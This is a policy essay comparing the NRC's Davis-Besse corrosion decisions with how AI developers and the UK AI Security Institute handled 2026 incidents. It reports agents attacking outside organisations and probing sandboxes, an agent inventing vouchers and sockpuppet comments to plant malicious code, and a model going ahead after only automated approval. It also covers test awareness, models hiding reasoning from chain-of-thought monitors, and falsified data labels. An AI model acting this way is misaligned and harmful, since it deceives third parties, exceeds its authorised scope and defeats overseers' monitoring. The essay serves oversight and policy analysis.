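GAO's consultants compared NRC's argument to that of a motorist who drives at 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time, keeps the car in the garage otherwise, and claims an average speed of 10. They also noted that NRC could make almost any risk look negligible by averaging it over ten years. GAO found no evidence that anybody at NRC had made the argument before February 2004, by which time GAO and its consultants had already challenged the estimate.

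A short exposure needs a limit meant for short exposures, although NRC was right that seven weeks of a risk is less serious than a year of it. The closest one in NRC's own guidance, for temporarily relaxing a plant's technical specifications, was a suggested limit of 5×10⁻⁷, a tenth of the figure NRC used for Davis-Besse. GAO conceded that this guidance was not directly relevant, though an NRC official had cited it as one of the standards behind the decision.

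The NRC's complaint about hindsight is a good answer to anyone who blames the staff for the hole, but it does not address the criticism that the staff's estimate exceeded the ceiling even without accounting for corrosion.

It is unclear how much the estimate mattered. Some officials told GAO that they had accepted the February date largely because of it, and another said he had ignored it. Sheron treated such estimates as a rough check and thought they mattered little unless they were wildly extreme. The guidance did not tell him how much weight to give them. GAO criticized how NRC reached the decision but, given the limited information the agency had at the time, did not necessarily question the decision itself.

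### The halts of 2026

AI developers stopped work for safety reasons several times in 2026. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described the suspension of some of its training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, in a report that Reuters relayed on 28 September.

Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ on when and why it began. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI, in a statement quoted by ANI, attributed it to a research model that gained limited access to the internet in September. The company says it resumed work on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. Press Trust of India, drawing on an earlier OpenAI report, gives the same date for the incident.

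Most of these halts affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data.

| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | Who decided | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Followed the attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning of its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI | OpenAI |
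| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days for reinforcement learning and internal use | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Public release planned for October | Still shelved when Reuters reported it | OpenAI | OpenAI |
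| Anthropic, summer | Followed its models' breaches of three organisations | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, pretraining | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining | Six weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic |

OpenAI used its September pause to look for faults. According to ANI, the company had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. Some reached the internet, and before restarting training, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found. The company also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

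A halt at an AI developer can therefore give people a chance to look properly, as the shutdown at Davis-Besse did. Unlike NRC, AI developers can test a model's confinement without stopping everything else, so they do not have to choose between shutting down and operating without an inspection. But OpenAI designed this test, ran it and decided what counted as passing. Its finding about the monitors also does not rule out difficult routes, and an able model might find one.

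### Who could order a halt

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to stop a frontier model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for refusing. The power covers what a company sells in Europe, but its reach over a training run in California is much less certain, given the dispute over whether the act covers research.

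The same article lets the Commission negotiate first. If the provider offers measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. FirstEnergy got its seven weeks through a similar exchange. A binding promise is better than the one the NRC accepted, because the Commission could punish a provider that broke it. But officials would still have to understand the measures well enough to know whether they reduced the risk.

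A US court could order a developer to stop some activity if someone with the right to sue asked for an injunction. A state attorney general might ask for one in a case like California's against OpenAI. A judge can grant a temporary injunction without being certain that harm will follow, so the legal standard is not the obstacle some NRC officials imagined. But whoever sues has to persuade the judge with evidence, and the developer holds most of it. Courts are also slow compared with an AI agent that can attack another company within days of escaping.

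Nobody else in the country can order a halt without a new law. The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft bill would change that, but either would need support in Washington, where President Trump has publicly opposed slowing AI down. He said in September that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He also vowed never to "stifle" the technology.

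Most proposals for limits have come from the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside each developer, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also proposed limits.

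The companies deserve credit for asking for limits when the government did not want to impose any. But an evaluator who finds a serious problem can only report it unless someone has agreed to stop when that happens. Any limit on pace also needs someone to judge when a developer has reached it. If the developer makes that judgment, it could adjust its assessment as the NRC's staff adjusted their risk estimate, where each step had a defensible reason and the final figure was below the threshold.

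### Stopping and restarting

Judging by events in August and September, OpenAI stopped more readily than FirstEnergy, which spent the autumn of 2001 arguing for more time. In September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in response to an incident involving limited internet access. It did so the same day, without waiting for an attack on an outside company.

Some of this difference is due to timing. The pauses came after an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company had become public. Before that, OpenAI's staff had let a test continue in June and had resumed testing in July, despite signs that agents were acting outside their instructions. NRC also required much more thorough inspections of reactor lids after the damage at Davis-Besse was known. The most important comparison is with how developers behave after a year without a public incident, and it is too early to make that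 comparison.

The AI halts in the table were also cheaper. When Davis-Besse shut down, FirstEnergy had to buy electricity elsewhere, which cost about $23 million during a routine 42-day outage in 2000, on GAO's figures. None of the AI halts took an existing product off the market, so the developers could keep earning from models already released, though the time they lost against rivals may have been worth more than the electricity. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a finished product based on its own tests.

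If no incident caused Anthropic's six-week delay, it was a precaution of a kind that FirstEnergy never took. In that case, though, the delay shows little about what Anthropic does when a warning sign appears and the schedule is tight.

A company can halt its own operations to stop a hazard while people investigate. At a nuclear plant, a halt also gives the decision to restart to a regulator that does not profit from it. After the discovery of corrosion at Davis-Besse in March 2002, FirstEnergy could not restart the plant without the NRC's approval. An NRC panel set conditions for the restart, including a new reactor lid and repairs to the programmes that should have found the corrosion, and held public meetings near the plant to discuss progress.

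The company's attitude to safety was one of the last issues on the panel's list. In a FirstEnergy survey in November 2003, about 17 percent of workers still believed that managers cared more about cost and schedule than about fixing safety and quality problems. The NRC let the plant restart the following March, two years after workers found the hole. OpenAI restarted after 11 days, when it was satisfied with its own repairs, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree. That difference matters more than the shorter time, which proves little because software takes less time to fix than a reactor lid.

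There is a reasonable argument for letting the developer decide when to restart. A company that expects to lose control of its schedule for two years if it stops will be slow to do so, and even slower to tell anyone why. If it can restart when it likes, it has less to fear from a false alarm and may pause over something as small as a brief connection to the internet. Outside control doesn't guarantee a halt either. The NRC had full power over Davis-Besse in November 2001 but persuaded itself not to use it.

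But this argument only supports letting developers start a halt freely, not letting them end one alone. A developer could publish its restart conditions in advance and have an outside evaluator confirm that it has met them. For a minor fault, the check might take a day. Under Collins's draft order, FirstEnergy could have restarted only after the NRC's staff accepted the inspection results. None of the AI halts in the table required outside approval to restart, and no outsider kept a developer stopped after it wanted to resume.

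## Behavioural evidence in place of physical evidence

After workers at Davis-Besse cleared the acid off the reactor's lid, nobody disputed that there was a hole in it. FirstEnergy, the NRC and federal prosecutors kept arguing about who had known what, but any of them could measure the hole and come back later to measure it again. The hole also left little doubt that the lid was damaged.

An agent that attacks the wrong computer leaves a record of its actions and often of its written reasoning. People can agree on every line of that record and still disagree about whether anything is wrong with the model, because that depends on the agent's instructions, how it interpreted its surroundings, and how it would act in other situations.

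OpenAI (2026) described a case in August that shows how much the setting matters. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had told the models in a hacking exercise that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. The invented name of one target happened to match a real web address. A model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. A count of incidents would not distinguish this break-in from the one at Hugging Face, where the agents recognised that their target was out of scope.

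The deposits and rust at Davis-Besse were ambiguous too, but inspecting the metal underneath would have settled the question. The closest equivalent to that metal in AI is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can copy the weights and study them indefinitely, but nobody can yet reliably tell from them whether the model will attack a stranger's server. So investigators mostly have to infer the fault from the model's behaviour.

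### The 122 runs at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own in July 2026. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents try to break into them. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

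On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressured a real maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. AISI had let the agents use the internet, so they had not broken out of the test environment.

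Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The comparison is weaker than it looks. AISI stressed that the actions "were not separate incidents", because most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the ten runs were not independent trials.

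AISI found fault with both the test and the model. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The agents also had no instructions about what they must not do with the internet. But in some runs, agents behaved the same way even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. Willison (2026), a blogger on AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters. His criticism of AISI's precautions is fair, but it does not explain why the agent invented people.

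The agent's beliefs are harder to establish. AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting on real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional exercise. Willison reproduced extracts from the technical report which suggest that the agent chose the project because it mistakenly thought the project was related to the task. When a member of the public warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then planned to post a supporting comment from a second account a few minutes later so that the comment would look independent. This suggests that the agent was trying to fool real people, but it might have written the same thing if it thought it was playing a part in an exercise. On 23 October, almost three months after the runs, AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had acted this way.

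### Running the test again

A developer or an outside tester can start fresh copies of a model from the same instructions, as many times as they can pay for, and change one thing at a time. Nobody could run a similar experiment at Davis-Besse, because it would have meant returning the reactor lid to its 1996 condition and letting it corrode again under different management.

AISI did this after the summer's incidents by building a simulation of a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models generated the simulated internet's responses, so the models being tested could not reach any real system. The filters against cyber misuse were again off. AISI counted how often each model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.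 GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed one in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a lower figure for what appears to be the same test, though the two figures may count different things. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. The system card also reports that attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs when AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly. Unclear instructions therefore explain most of the attacks, but they cannot explain the remaining two.

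The repeated runs also showed a pattern that would not have been visible in a single incident. Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases and received only automated replies. In 27% it went ahead anyway, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra attacked most often but was also the only model that asked first, so it is hard to say that it was simply the most reckless.

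In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues extended the method by varying 12 features of a model's situation and estimating how much each one affected its misconduct. The features with the largest effects included the model's instructions about its goal, conflicts between goals, and whether it was told to act independently. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges critics' objection that people doing this kind of research find alarming behaviour because they deliberately search for it. Measuring how the rate of misconduct changes with the conditions answers part of that objection, although researchers still have to choose the conditions.

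OpenAI can also test two models, such as Astra and Sol, in the same situations. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work with coding agents, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had both models continue it in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. A nuclear regulator could not compare two reactor designs this closely, because no two plants have had the same history.

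Developers can also re-examine old records. After its models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million matches. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. But a second reading can change the diagnosis. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the new assessment contradicts the explanation Anthropic gave in July, when it disclosed three of the four incidents. What the agents did in those three had not changed. Investigators can also revise their explanation of a corroded lid, but they start from damage that everyone can see.

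A test can itself be faulty. In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its most heavily defended simulated network in every completed run. It also disclosed that a set-up error had given them a better starting position than intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. AISI can correct the error and repeat the test, so such a mistake does much less harm than it would in a reactor.

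### When the model recognises a test

All this testing is useful only if a model behaves in tests roughly as it would elsewhere. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The nuclear industry never had this problem of test awareness with its reactor lids, because steel corrodes at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching.

Test awareness appears to be growing. In an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Apollo Research tested a late version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and found that the model's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. The 2025 run and Apollo's tests used different methods, so their results do not form a single trend.

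In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates like Astra's were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them. An inspector who finds no cracks in a nozzle seldom has to consider whether the inspection itself changed the result.

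Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI called it the main limitation of its simulated attacks. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, its 29.2% is a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. However, in some earlier incidents, models from other developers said that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went outside their scope. A model that attacks only what it thinks is fake is still dangerous if it mistakes a real target for a fake one.

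OpenAI tried to account for test awareness when it compared Astra and Sol on coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it can exclude only the cases where a model stated its suspicion.

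More realistic tests should help, and AISI has built a tool for making them. Monitoring a model during real work also helps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model emerged only after the first round of tests, when the company's own staff were using it under monitoring. But a model doing real work already has access to things it could damage.

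### Reasoning that is harder to read

Investigators can't rely on an agent to tell them what it intended. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that models that had cheated in AISI's hacking tests often failed to admit it when AISI questioned them. Investigators instead use the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It showed, for example, that Astra considered the limits of its task before it broke them. The chain of thought is the best evidence investigators have for telling a misunderstanding from a deliberate breach, so it matters that Astra's is less informative than its predecessor's.

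OpenAI tested this by giving a second model Astra's chain of thought and asking it what Astra had done. The second model did worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra writes less, sometimes almost nothing, and leaves out more of the evidence.

Astra is also much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 at controlling its reasoning on request. OpenAI gave the models ordinary problems along with a rule about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window and still gave the right answer, so a reader could not have learned from that passage how it reached the answer.

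OpenAI gives some reasons not to draw strong conclusions from this. The most worrying results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary text on another subject. When Astra followed instructions to carry out sabotage, a specialised monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and Astra had some success keeping an alert below the level that pages the security team.

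These are good reasons to think that monitoring still works in 2026. They are less reassuring about later models, because OpenAI does not yet know why Astra became so good at controlling its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that go beyond its chain of thought. Until developers have such methods, an investigator could have a complete log of an incident and understand it less well than the log of a similar incident a year earlier.

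### Retraining a model

By the time FirstEnergy replaced the lid at Davis-Besse, everyone knew what had corroded the old one. But a developer can get rid of a model's bad behaviour without learning what produced it, by penalising the behaviour in training until it stops. The model would then pass the same test whether it had lost the tendency to behave that way, learned to avoid the behaviour only in situations like those it was trained on, or learned to recognise when someone is checking.

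After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took some of the hardest hacking tasks from ExploitGym and placed a decoy near each one, a system that the agent could attack to get the answer but that was not its assigned target. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on such decoys, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. On its own, this is decent evidence that Astra had learned something general about staying within its task.

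AISI's simulation put the two models in the opposite order, with Astra attacking more than four times as often as Sol. Someone who had seen only one of the tests would probably have felt sure which model was safer. Both results could be right, because OpenAI's decoys were part of the test equipment, whereas AISI's targets were outside projects on a simulated internet. Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning to leave other people's software alone. Or it may have treated AISI's targets as fake and therefore acceptable to attack. These explanations call for different fixes, and the two percentages alone cannot show which is correct.

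OpenAI warns in the system card that a rate of zero on the decoys does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. It expanded its discussion of such limits on 9 September, six days after publishing the card.

A developer can also preserve the evidence when it retrains a model by keeping a copy of the earlier version. It can then compare the two versions in situations that the retraining did not cover. If the new version behaves better only in the situations it was trained on, the retraining has probably left the underlying cause in place.

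### How much one incident should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an overseer might weigh evidence like this. An agent has attacked an outside organisation during a test. The cause is either a flaw in this test, such as a misleading prompt, or a general disposition, meaning that the model would do similar things in many settings. Before the incident, the overseer gives the general disposition a 10% chance, and she thinks an incident is three times as likely with the disposition as without it.

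Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. The overseer multiplies her prior odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence is under each explanation. If she gives one explanation a 10% chance, her odds are 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely under that explanation as under the alternative raises them to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

| Evidence | Calculation | Chance of a general disposition |
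|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | 1/9 | 10% |
| One incident | 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 | 25% |
| A second, independent incident | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | 50% |
| A second incident with the same cause | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 | 25% |
| One incident, then a clean retest | 1/3 × 0.30/0.95 ≈ 0.11 | about 10% |
| The same, but the model often recognises the retest | 1/3 × 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.28 | about 22% |

A second incident adds evidence only if it could have turned out differently. If the same misleading prompt produced both incidents, the overseer would expect the second whichever explanation was true, so it should not change her mind. If she had treated AISI's 19 actions as independent, she would have multiplied her odds by three 19 times and reached more than 100 million to one. Anthropic's four incidents may not be independent either, because they all happened in tests built by one outside partner. Incidents at OpenAI,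 Anthropic and AISI are more independent of one another, but they too mostly involved hacking tests with some safeguards switched off.

The last two rows cover a retest after somebody has corrected the flaw. Suppose a harmless model would stay clean 95% of the time, and a model with the disposition only 30% of the time. A clean result then lowers the overseer's estimate from 25% to about 10%, where she started. But if the model with the disposition often recognises the retest and stays clean 80% of the time, the same result lowers her estimate only to about 22%. She would need about seven clean retests of this kind to be as reassured as by one of the first kind. That figure assumes the seven are independent, which they would not be if the model recognised all of them by the same clue.

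The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 50% would be at 75% after the first incident, while the overseer in the table was at 25%, and both would have reasoned correctly from the same log. Once the hole at Davis-Besse was found, different starting estimates could not have led to that kind of disagreement about whether the lid was damaged, because an undamaged lid had practically no chance of producing the same evidence.

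The example leaves out at least one possibility, which is that the test is flawed and the model also has a bad disposition. AISI's prompts were faulty, but some agents misbehaved without them, which suggests that both may have been true in July. A developer could still draw on the calculation by publishing, before a retest, its estimate of how often a model with the disposition would pass. If the estimate is 80%, outsiders will know before the developer has a good result to announce that a pass would be weak evidence.

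## Rapid model turnover and the missing design basis

The NRC and a licensee agree in advance how to interpret certain observations about a whole reactor, so that nobody has to decide with a restart date approaching. A developer that publishes its pass mark before a retest does the same for one test, but frontier developers have few agreements of this kind. They also replace their models so often that a warning about one model can seem out of date before anybody has explained it.

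### What a limit settles in advance

A reactor's design basis covers what the plant must withstand and what each part must do. The liner at Davis-Besse was there only to resist corrosion, but by early 2002 it was probably holding the pressure by itself at one spot while the plant ran normally. Someone judging the plant only by its results would have missed that it had already lost part of a barrier its design basis required.

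Technical specifications turn the design basis into instructions. A typical one states a condition the plant must meet, how often staff must check it, what they must do if it isn't met, and how long they have to do it. For example, one specification bans pressure boundary leaks and gives staff 36 hours to complete the required response. Staff who confirm such a leak don't have to estimate how dangerous it is, and FirstEnergy could not have relaxed the rule without the NRC's approval.

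Limits can also mislead. The nozzle beside the hole leaked at one-fortieth of the rate allowed by the 1973 limit on unidentified leakage. The strict ban had a different weakness. A month after workers found the hole, one of NRC's staff told the agency's expert advisory committee that "we are managing this issue through leakage detection", according to the transcript, NRC's *Materials and Metallurgy (CRDM)* (2002). NRC would therefore usually learn that a nozzle had cracked only after the crack had gone right through and the plant had broken the rule. Ultrasound can find a crack earlier, but the staff had not yet decided whether to require it.

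### Evidence from similar reactors

When plants share a design, a fault at one is evidence about the others. Davis-Besse was a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and all six of its sister reactors had cracked nozzles. NRC also used a more general ranking that the industry had proposed, which compared each reactor with Oconee by its time at full power, adjusted for temperature. The ranking sorted plants into high, moderate and low susceptibility, with a separate group for those already known to have cracks or leaks.

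By April 2002 the ranking had predicted cracking fairly well. Inspectors had found cracks at two plants in the moderate group, Crystal River 3 and Millstone 2, and at none in the low group. But Crystal River 3 was another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, so in that case the manufacturer predicted cracking better than the formula did.

The low group's clean record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because none of those plants had used ultrasound and some might have looked only at the top of the insulation. When a committee member asked whether he should take only "cold comfort" from the record, an NRC engineer offered him "warm comfort" instead. At Millstone 2, the insulation blocked the view of the lid from above, so the crew had to use ultrasound. They found three nozzles with cracks partway through the wall, which the NRC engineer said a visual inspection from above would have missed.

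Somebody still has to pass the warning on, which famously did not happen after an earlier incident at Davis-Besse. In September 1977 a relief valve there stuck open. The reactor was losing water, but the level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. The operators concluded that there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The mistake did no serious harm because the plant was running at only 9 percent of full power and an operator closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

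Bert Dunn, one of the Babcock & Wilcox engineers who saw the danger, warned in internal memos in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and he wanted the company to give operators clearer instructions. The company had still not sent them on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open on its reactor at Three Mile Island. The operators misread the rising water level in the same way and cut the cooling, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, laid out this history later that year.

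A quarter-century later, GAO found that NRC still had no adequate system for checking whether its responses to past incidents had solved the underlying problems. Reviews of incidents at other plants had already identified poor communication as a problem, and it contributed to the failure at Davis-Besse too.

### Thresholds that the developer writes

No frontier model has a design basis in the nuclear sense, because nobody can yet list the conditions a model must withstand and show that it will withstand them. Developers instead have safety frameworks, an idea METR proposed in 2023. Twelve companies had adopted such policies when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which notes that developers may update the policies as they learn more.

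OpenAI keeps revising its safety rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The company also expects to keep changing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that it wrote for Californian and European law. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that its safety rulebook was outdated and said it was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

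Frequent revision makes sense for a technology this poorly understood, and the 1973 leak limit would have benefited from it. But OpenAI can revise its limits without anyone's consent. It could tighten a limit after an incident, as it seems to have done in August, or loosen one that a valuable model is about to fail. A simple protection would bar a developer from changing any limit it is currently applying to a finished model.

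Limits that a company writes itself can still restrict its work, much as a technical specification does. After OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have a "critical" level of hacking ability, it required its strictest security for any work on them. In August it reported that a significant number of those workloads were still paused because they did not yet meet the new standard.

But these thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack did far less harm than that. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many smaller harms. Still, a capability threshold does little to define how often a model may step outside its task.

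Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Unless somebody set a limit beforehand, people are free to call that rate a violation or an improvement on the last model.

Without a fixed limit, developers usually compare a new model with the previous one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users truthfully what it had done. The comparison worked because the drop was large enough to notice, but it would work less well against a slow decline. If the rate of misbehavior rose 5 percent with each new model, each increase might pass as noise, but after 30 increases the rate would be more than four times as high (1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3).

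The limits that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed at the end of November would at least be shared between companies. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. They favour measuring that level by perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability p, then over a text of N words

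perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. (In practice models predict fragments of words.)

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from letting a model reason step by step. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one was far more capable. The 1973 leak limit had a similar flaw because it was tied to the instruments of its day. The other evaluations might make up for the flaw in perplexity. But outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published for its own models, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

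One advantage of having no limit is that an engineer at an AI company cannot dismiss an anomaly just because it is below the limit, as the NRC's inspectors did with the leakage. The advantage is probably small, because the engineer also has no limit to cite when trying to persuade colleagues that something is wrong.

### Thirty models in the time of one lid

At Davis-Besse, the same reactor lid corroded for at least four years. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into an index of model capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time a model spent at the top of that index was about seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would change about 30 times in four years. Any one company replaces its models more slowly, since the lead also passes between companies, but OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra within about a month of GPT-6 Astra.

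A warning about a model that nobody uses any more is easy to dismiss. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes two of them in some detail. In October 2025 a model that could not find the information it needed for a test uploaded a file to the internet and later tried to cite it as a source. In April 2026 an agent in a group that was supposed to work only with local files put the files on the public internet to share them with the other agents.

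By September, when outsiders heard about the first of these, the leader on an index like Epoch's would have changed about seven times at the usual rate. Yet the agents in July were also trying to cheat on a test and passing each other material through unauthorised channels. The fault seems to have been in something OpenAI's models had in common, such as how the company rewarded them.

Successive models can share parts of their design, as sister reactors do, so replacing a model may not remove its flaws. For example, OpenAI hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. To judge whether an old warning still applies, an overseer would need to know which models share a base, training tasks and grading software. The NRC had similar information about reactors and used it to decide which licensees had to inspect first.

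Speed also has benefits. A shutdown as long and expensive as the one at Davis-Besse would give any licensee a reason not to look for faults. An AI developer can sometimes repair a fault in days, so it has less to lose by admitting it. It can also turn the fault into a test for every later model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this worked with a model the company had trained for long tasks. Staff using the model internally saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

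OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day its investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Whatever it had learned from that model had not protected the hacking tests it was running at about the same time. A new test can reveal a known problem only in the models and settings where somebody runs it, much as Dunn's memos helped nobody outside the company that received them.

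Fast turnover probably makes a developer less likely to tolerate a known fault in one model, because a replacement is always coming, but it makes a fault that persists across models easier to tolerate. Finding the root cause of a serious incident can take months, and by then the developer may have retired the model and the people who understood it may be busy with the next one.

### What a safety case would fix in advance

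A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offers safety cases as one way to do so. The method suits a fast-moving technology because it does not need a fixed design. The developer states a claim about a particular model and the evidence it depends on, and the claim no longer holds if that evidence fails.

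On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

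Some of the September guidelines resemble technical specifications. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set levels that block further progress. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically, and developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. A lenient level for test awareness would block very little, but a strict one might have blocked Astra, since Apollo's tests of that model found signs of test awareness in more than 40% of samples.

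Apollo's work inside OpenAI, which is meant to complement the company's safety cases, gives a better idea of what a developer might set in advance. Apollo will assess four claims about "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes all four, and their wording suggests what would invalidate each one.

| Claim | Observation that would void it | Why people might miss it |
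|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | A training task that rewarded an agent for secretly getting round a safeguard | The grader may have recorded a success |
| Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke the model do not elicit subversion | A confirmed attempt in such a test | The model may recognise the test |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A single attempt, successful or not | The monitors may not cover that setting |
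| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A subversive act with no sign of it in the model's reasoning | Someone has to catch the act by other means |

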